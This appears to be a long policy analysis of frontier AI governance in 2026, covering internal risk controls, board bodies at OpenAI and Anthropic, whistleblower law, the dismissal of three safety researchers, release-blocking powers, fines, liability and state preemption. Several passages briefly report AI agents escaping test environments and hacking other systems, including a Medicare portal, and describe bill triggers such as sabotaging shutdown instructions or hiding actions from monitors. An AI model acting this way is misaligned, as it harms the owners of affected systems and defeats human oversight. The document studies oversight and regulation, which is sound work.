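An evaluator's report may have no effect unless someone inside the company is required to read it and act on it. Governance duties set out who in the company must know about a risk, who decides what to do about it, and who is accountable for that decision.

Without such rules, a warning can reach senior people and go no further. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October in which twenty House Democrats repeated an account from The New York Times. According to that account, two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. If the account is accurate,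 the executives knew about the gap and put the release schedule first. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had to tell the board.

### Three layers of control

Banks commonly divide risk control into three layers, often called the three lines of defence. The staff who take a risk also run the day-to-day controls on it. Separate risk and compliance staff set limits and check that the first group keeps to them. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board, so that the managers they examine cannot withhold the findings from it.

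Suppose a research team at a frontier developer wants to let 2,000 copies of an unreleased model start training runs overnight.

1. **The research team** limits which systems the copies can reach, switches on the monitors and names a person to answer alarms. If a copy gets somewhere it should not, the head of research answers for it.
2. **A risk team** that does not report to the head of research reviews the plan before anything starts. It tries to get a copy past the limits and asks who will be awake at 3 a.m. It can refuse, or take the disagreement to the chief executive.
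3. **Internal auditors** pick twenty such approvals some months later and go through the records. They check whether each review came before the copies started and whether the monitors covered all of them. Their report goes to a committee of the board.

The risk team should catch a bad plan. The auditors should catch a risk team that has begun to approve everything.

This structure does not guarantee effective oversight. Many of the banks that needed rescuing in 2008 had all three layers on paper, but the traders brought in the revenue and often outranked the people checking them. A safety team at an AI company racing to release its next model could easily end up in the same position.

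### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the banking model. A signatory can meet its commitment by assigning oversight to a board committee or another independent body and making executives responsible for managing the risks their own work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks, and someone such as a head of internal audit checks the whole arrangement.

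Under the Code's pattern, the executive who monitors risk stays out of the business that produces it. Anthropic combined the two roles in October 2024, when it put Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, in charge of carrying out its safety policy as Responsible Scaling Officer. Few people could have understood the models better, but he was then judging the safety of research he helped lead.

California's SB 53 requires much less. A large developer's framework must describe the "internal governance practices" for carrying it out, but the company decides what those are. The law does not require a named officer, a board committee or internal audit. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its safety evidence before it releases a model or uses one "extensively" internally. The 2,000 copies would probably count as extensive use, while a trial with twenty might not.

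The FRONTIER Act, in the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, drops the word "extensively", so the framework would also have to cover the decision to run the small trial. The bill repeats California's phrase about governance practices and does not directly order a company to appoint a responsible officer. But the yearly auditor must assess how the company designates and empowers such people, so a company that had appointed nobody could expect a poor report. A company must name three contacts when it registers, but the main one only has to receive inquiries, which a junior lawyer could do.

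The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron, requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its accounts. The FRONTIER Act also lacks this kind of duty. It requires signatures from the lead auditor and the verification organisation's lead assessor, but none from anyone at the developer. Requiring the chief executive to sign the company's response to each assessment would take almost no effort, and would make it much harder to claim later that a warning never reached the top.

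### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a group of directors who oversee the company's safety decisions. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in September 2024. The other members at that time were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the former NSA director Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee after sitting on an earlier version of it.

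When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that protect the committee's authority. The committee can order safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's risk thresholds. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and can observe the company's board but is not a member.

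There is no public record of the committee stopping a release, and Kolter declined to say in a November 2025 interview whether it ever had. The best recent opportunity to see it at work came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns behind the delay. Neither account mentions the committee. It may have pressed for the delay in private, or management may have acted before the committee needed to.

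OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff body below the committee, reviews safety evidence and advises management. In 2025 its chair served for one year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The drawback of a short term is that a chair who expects to return to a product team the next year has a reason to avoid conflict with it.

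Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors, and in time a majority. The first five trustees, named in 2023, came mostly from charities and research organisations. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, became a trustee in 2025. The trust appointed the software executive Jay Kreps to the board in 2024 and Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

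Anthropic's trustees cannot forbid a release themselves. They can choose directors who would forbid it, and those directors can replace the chief executive, but this takes months. An embedded evaluator with an urgent warning would do better to take it to OpenAI's committee than to the trustees, who would have to persuade Anthropic's board. Anthropic has also said that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

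OpenAI's history suggests a further limit on both bodies. In November 2023, its board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that about 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. He was soon back. Delaying a model is a much smaller step than firing a founder, but directors who wanted to delay a very profitable model would probably remember what happened.

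### Laws that protect employees who report a danger

Employees often see a problem long before an auditor or a director does, but their employer controls their pay and, frequently, their right to speak. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

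SB 53 forbids both retaliation and contracts that block protected reports. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so employees there rely on section 740 of the state's general labour law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would apply nationwide.

| | SB 53 (California) | Section 740 (New York) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
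| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of federal law on AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; security lapses that could let foreigners obtain the technology |
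| To whom | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | A superior or a public body | Federal agencies, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |

California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees, but mainly when they report a breach of the law, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve one.

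Sayidali and colleagues consider how the rules would apply to an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and told the government. Under SB 53, that employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one software company would probably not qualify unless the employee could also point to a violation of SB 53. Grassley's bill would protect this employee best because it has no such threshold and mentions national security, which helps in a hacking case.

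Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes.

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees who would rather not report outside the company. Employees can use it to report catastrophic danger or breaches of the law, and the developer must give them monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A warning like the one before the Hugging Face breach would reach the board through this channel if the employee used it and the warning met the law's definition of danger.

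The FRONTIER Act has no clause against retaliation. It would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but would require officials to review only developers' reports. Jay Obernolte, one of its lead authors, also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, so he may expect the two to work together. If only the FRONTIER Act passed, an employee could report an incident but would have no protection under it if the company identified them.

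### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had been working on a commitment by AI companies not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the firings. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face inquiry. The investigators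 found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with him. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not published the details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

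The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put it in writing. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had opened by mistake and reported at once. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

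Outsiders cannot settle this from the public record. A company can have a sound reason for a dismissal that it cannot fairly publish. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent internal critics at once without giving them a written explanation, so their suspicion is also reasonable. The effect on colleagues is the same whoever is right. In an X post quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

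None of the laws in the table would protect an employee who talked to METR or Greenblatt, because none lists private evaluators among the people an employee may tell. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, made the same point about current California law and added that such disclosures probably should not be protected. Companies would struggle to keep secrets if employees could lawfully share them with any group that called itself a safety organisation.

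SB 53 fits the researchers' internal complaints better, because it protects reports to a superior. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, and Balesni had discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. They would still have to show reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger of catastrophe, which is difficult for a warning about future designs. If they could also show that their reports contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. It would then have to give a court the reasons it has kept from the public. Grassley's bill would make it easier to show reasonable cause, since it does not require a danger of catastrophe.

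The gap will matter more as embedded assessments spread. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors and licensed assessors may interview a developer's staff, but an employee who answered them frankly and then lost their job would have no claim under the bill. Congress could extend the whistleblower rules to cover disclosures to government-licensed assessors and to evaluators the company has invited in. That would answer most of Bullock's objection, because somebody would already have vetted these people to handle secrets. The change would have covered Korbak's work with METR, but may not have covered Balesni's exchange with Greenblatt, because the proposal was separate from the investigation METR had hired Greenblatt to help with.

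OpenAI could fix part of the problem without waiting for Congress. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers' letter asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. Written rules would also help OpenAI, which could then cite the rule an employee had broken.

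## Whether an overseer may stop a release

Testers, auditors, directors and employees can all warn a developer that a model is dangerous. The sharpest disagreement over AI oversight is whether a public official may then stop the company from releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic published opposing answers eight days apart in June 2026.

### Five powers

Suppose government testers find on a Friday that a new model can coach a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer plans to release it on Monday. The government might have any of these powers, listed from weakest to strongest:

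1. **Publish the finding.** Customers, journalists and investors learn about the danger, but the developer can release the model anyway.
2. **Recommend changes.** The testers ask for a better filter on biology questions. The developer may have to reply in public, but it can refuse.
3. **Fine the developer.** The release goes ahead, and the developer pays if it broke a rule.
4. **Restrict the model in an emergency.** An official orders the developer to hold the model back or withdraw it, usually for a limited time and on evidence of serious danger.
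5. **Require approval in advance.** The developer cannot release the model until an official says yes.

Officials can stop a release under either an emergency power or an approval rule. If they do nothing, the developer can release the model under an emergency power but not under an approval rule. An understaffed agency is therefore mainly a problem for the public under an emergency power and for the developer under an approval rule.

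The strongest penalty under California's SB 53 is a fine. According to CSIS, the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do have become law.

### The two company proposals

OpenAI's blueprint would require testing by CAISI but leave the release decision to the developer. OpenAI says CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments".

The blueprint adds some pressure through government purchasing by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer would satisfy that rule by completing the evaluation, even if its system did badly.

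Anthropic's position is stronger, though how much stronger varies between documents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airliners and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails to meet high safety standards. Qualified third parties would test the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

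The accompanying policy framework from Anthropic (2026) is more hedged. It calls for a way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, says there is much room for debate about how, and suggests that lawmakers could start with something lighter. In the version it sketches, an agency could act on four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
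- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. This is closer to an emergency power than to the approval system in aviation, where a manufacturer needs a certificate before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft. The outside evaluator would mainly review the developer's risk report, which comes out every six months, so a company could release several models between reviews.

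| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, before release | An independent evaluator, private or governmental |
| After a bad finding | The developer publishes it with a response, and may release the model | An agency may seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use |
| If the evaluation does not happen | The developer may release the model once the deadline passes | The agency may treat this as a violation |
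| Protection against abuse by officials | CAISI has no power to block | Fixed grounds, equal treatment of developers and review by a court |

The third row matters most in practice because there are few qualified testers. A shortage would let OpenAI's models be released untested. Under Anthropic's plan, it could put a developer in breach through no fault of its own, unless the agency made allowances.

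### The argument for a power to stop releases

The case for letting an overseer stop a release rests on four premises: some harms are irreversible, tests can reveal the danger in time, penalties imposed afterwards deter too little, and officials can decide quickly and fairly. Someone who rejects one premise can still accept some form of the power, because some premises matter more for advance approval than for emergency orders.

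**Some harms are irreversible.** Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, or a model's weights once the developer has published them.

The best objection to letting an overseer stop a release is that most frontier models run on their developers' own servers, so a company can switch one off if something goes wrong. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user on 12 June 2026 after an order from the Commerce Department. If a company can withdraw a model within a day, waiting for trouble might seem good enough.

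But withdrawal does not undo what users have already done with the model. Someone who used it to obtain a working laboratory protocol still has the protocol. The company also has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal. The premise is therefore strong for open-weight models and for biological weapons. It is weaker for a hosted model whose worst likely effect is fraud, because courts can order compensation.

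**Tests can reveal the danger in time to stop a release.** Problems with testing, such as models recognising that they are being tested, are mainly reasons to distrust a pass, since a model that writes a working attack during a test can clearly write one.

An emergency power to stop a release can work even if tests catch only some dangerous models. A rule requiring approval before release needs better tests, because the public will naturally read approval as a sign of safety, and today's tests cannot show that a model is safe. Amodei accepts that good tests were hard to design in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but he thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview has changed this, at least for cyberattacks.

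**Penalties afterwards deter too little.** Take a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, which is what Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters come to $68 billion a year, or about $186 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine is up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a violation that lasted a whole year would cost:

$1 million × 365 = $365 million

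That is about two days' revenue. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act is 3% of annual worldwide turnover:

0.03 × $68 billion = $2.04 billion

The table adds the ordinary fine under the AI Kill Switch Act and the heavier fines that two American bills reserve for companies that defy an order.

| Maximum penalty | Cost over a year | Share of annual revenue | Days of revenue |
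|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation: $1 million a day | $365 million | 0.5% | 2 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation: $2 million a day | $730 million | 1.1% | 4 |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover | $2.04 billion | 3% | 11 |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order: $10 million a day | $3.65 billion | 5.4% | 20 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order: $20 million a day | $7.3 billion | 10.7% | 39 |

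A year-long violation is unlikely, because the Attorney General could ask a court to end it, but several violations at once would multiply the daily fines. The AI Act bases the European fine on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion, according to Fortune's account of its securities filing. If that quarter was typical of 2025, the largest fine the Commission could impose on Anthropic in 2026 would be about $168 million, less than half of the American figure.

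Small fines can make it profitable to break the rules. Suppose the company releases a model six weeks early without publishing the required report, and this raises its revenue by 1% over those weeks. It gains about $78 million and pays at most $42 million in fines, even if the government catches it every time.

Higher fines could deter a company from releasing a model early. Anthropic's framework would scale fines with global revenue and increase them for repeat offenders. At $20 million a day, a release 42 days early would cost $840 million in fines, and no sensible company would accept that.

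Larger fines would deter a company that knows it is breaking a rule, but they would do much less to deter one that believes its model is safe and so doesn't expect to be fined. Most of the fines are also for missing reports or broken promises, so a developer that filed everything on time and then released a dangerous model might owe nothing.

Critics of approval power most doubt the premise that officials can decide quickly and fairly, and the Trump administration gave them a good example in 2026.

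### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Four days later, Hegseth signed a formal finding that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

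The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation on 27 August as unconstitutional retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage.

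On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. The law in the California case requires an "adversary" who might commit sabotage. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority thought that training a model to refuse certain tasks fitted that description. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label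 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

The case tests approval power only indirectly, because the Pentagon was deciding what to buy and Anthropic could go on selling Claude to everybody else. But it shows officials moving from a dispute over contract terms to a national-security finding within days. The courts took much longer to check them, and the first final ruling came 177 days after Hegseth's finding. In April the Washington court had refused to pause the designation even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). By then a judge in California had blocked a wider government ban.

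Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

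If officials blocked a company's newest model, the company could not wait six months for a judge to rule. If officials can use this power to punish a company they dislike, the threat alone may make it give in.

Supporters of approval power can reply that American officials already stop releases without it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and, DW reports, Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order made Anthropic switch off both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. That explanation gives other developers little idea of what test they would have to pass.

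The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

Declining to create a formal power to stop releases therefore does not protect developers from arbitrary intervention. A statute with narrow grounds, written reasons and short deadlines might protect them better than the current mix of procurement and export law. The two Pentagon rulings suggest that its definitions would have to be very precise, since the outcome of one depended on a single broad verb.

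### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is an attempt at such a statute. The bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be partial, so the Secretary might block public access to the pathogen model but leave it available to vetted laboratories.

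Suppose the Secretary served an order on 1 June. The process would run as follows:

- **1 June:** A provisional order takes effect on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
- **By 11 June:** The developer may ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence.
- **By 11 July:** The Secretary rules on the hearing.
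- **15 July:** The Secretary issues a final order with written reasons. Without one, the provisional order would lapse the next day, 45 days after it began.
- **13 October:** The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it.

Until the final order was issued, the developer could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, would have up to 45 days to review the Secretary's own decision. After that, a court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

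A 45-day provisional order would give the Secretary little time to investigate a possible biological weapon, but it would be a very long delay for a company whose rivals release a new model every few weeks. To limit the damage from a mistaken order, the bill would bar the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. It would also require the Secretary to tell Congress within three days and to answer a request to lift the order within 14. But the bill requires publication only of final orders, so the public might never learn of a provisional one.

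Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause might not have prevented the events of 2026. The Pentagon's stated concern was whether Claude would work reliably, so the clause would not have applied. The June export controls are less clear, because a court would have to decide how far the Commerce Department had acted from fear of a catastrophe. An official who wanted to avoid section 8 could cite foreign access or military reliability instead.

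The standard is also too high for some worrying cases. If an assessor concluded that a model was probably safe but that the evidence was poor, as METR did with Anthropic's models in October, the Secretary would have no obvious ground for an order.

### The shutdown bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security cut off particular accounts or shut down a whole AI system. The bill requires an order to be "proportionate." Lieu describes the response as graduated, with restrictions first and a shutdown only if those are not enough.

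The Secretary can act only after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The Secretary therefore could not stop a first release, even if the test results were alarming. Because of the bill's revenue test, a company could also argue that the bill does not cover a model released in March 2027 until 2028, though a regulator would probably count earlier versions of the same product.

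A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite default, since an agency that misses its deadline can no longer influence the decision.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to setting a condition on release. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. The department would use the test results to draft a plan for permanent rules.

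| | Who decides | What triggers the power | Could it stop a first release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident that has already happened | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Refusal to take part in testing | Yes, but only for developers that refuse |
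| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act, or serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Not by requiring approval; the Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market |

### The European Commission's powers

Of the four, only the EU's powers are law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand that a developer reduce a risk, or withdraw or recall a model. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

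The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time against the largest American developers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

These would be awkward first cases. The companies can argue that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers what happened. Even if they lost, the Commission's strongest remedy is to take a product off the European market, but the harm came from work inside the companies. The threat of losing European customers might still persuade them to change how they run tests. A fine requires only a breach of the Act, so it seems more likely than a ban if the Commission finds against them.

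### Liability

Liability lets the people a model harms sue its developer for their losses. Nobody in government has to judge the model beforehand, and the developer's potential bill grows with the damage. If a model destroyed $3 billion of hospital records and the developer reported it ten days late, the FRONTIER Act would fine the developer at most $10 million for the delay. A successful lawsuit could cost the developer the full $3 billion, and a company with $68 billion in revenue could probably pay it.

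For losses of that size, liability might do more than fines to make developers careful. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, which is sometimes how the public learns what managers knew.

Liability works much less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Consider a hypothetical model with a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Its developer is worth $500 billion and would give up $1 billion in profit by holding the model back. The expected harm to the world is $5 billion (0.001 × $5 trillion), so the model should be held back. But the developer's expected loss is only $500 million (0.001 × $500 billion), so it expects to profit from the release. A power to stop the release would address this case, but a larger damages award would not, because the developer could not pay it.

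Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm. If a criminal used the model to attack a power grid, the developer would blame the criminal and might win the case.

Government approval can also limit a company's liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred many state-law claims over its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over the warnings on an approved drug. An AI developer with a government certificate would argue that the certificate protects it as approval did in *Riegel*. Anthropic's framework would rule this out, since complying with federal rules would give the developer no immunity and no presumption in its favour. OpenAI opposes only "blanket" safe harbours, which leaves room for narrower ones.

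Under OpenAI's plan, liability would have to be the main restraint on a developer after a bad test result. Publishing the result would help plaintiffs, because a developer that ignored CAISI's warning would struggle to persuade a jury that it had been careful. But the blueprint does not specify what standard of care a developer would owe or which harms would count as severe. In a line-by-line analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan calls this backstop the hardest part to define, and Congress would have to write it almost from scratch.

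## State, federal and European rules

If Congress passed one of the federal bills, it would also have to decide what happens to existing state laws. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can stop states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. This is called *preemption*. A federal rule that sets a "ceiling" blocks stricter state rules, while one that sets a "floor" allows them.

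Suppose a federal law requires a compliance audit once a year, while a state requires one every six months and wants the auditor to judge whether the safety plan is good enough. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state could not enforce its rule, and the developer would have one audit a year. If it is a floor, the developer would have two audits a year, plus an opinion on its plan. A state rule requiring an audit only every two years would make no difference in either case, because the developer would still need the yearly federal one.

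The stricter state's rule would in practice affect the whole country, because an auditor would struggle to inspect only the part of a company that serves one state. Many opponents of federal preemption are counting on this effect, which its supporters dislike.

### Five attempts to limit state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress made the first federal proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that offered no safety rules in return. Senator Ted Cruz's version made federal broadband money conditional on states agreeing to the pause, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. An attempt to put preemption in the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

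President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and it cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed courts to rule against the laws or states to change them. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

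Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It also called for child protection plans for popular chatbots and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. California already required a safety plan and incident reports from any developer large enough to fall under the bill, so those parts would have added fairly little work. Fiefia withdrew the bill. He unseated a state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

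In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan responded on 4 June with a 269-page draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos persuaded her to support a bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank.

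For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws on how companies develop models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause in court against other state measures. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

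Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the range of state laws at risk but dropped the time limit. Trahan's November outline of a revised version would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum.

| Proposal | State rules it would block | Duration | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | AI laws in general | 10 years | None |
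| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically on developing models | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports and six-monthly outside audits, also for 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) (July 2026) | New duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No limit | Safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits and, for the largest developers, continuing assessment |
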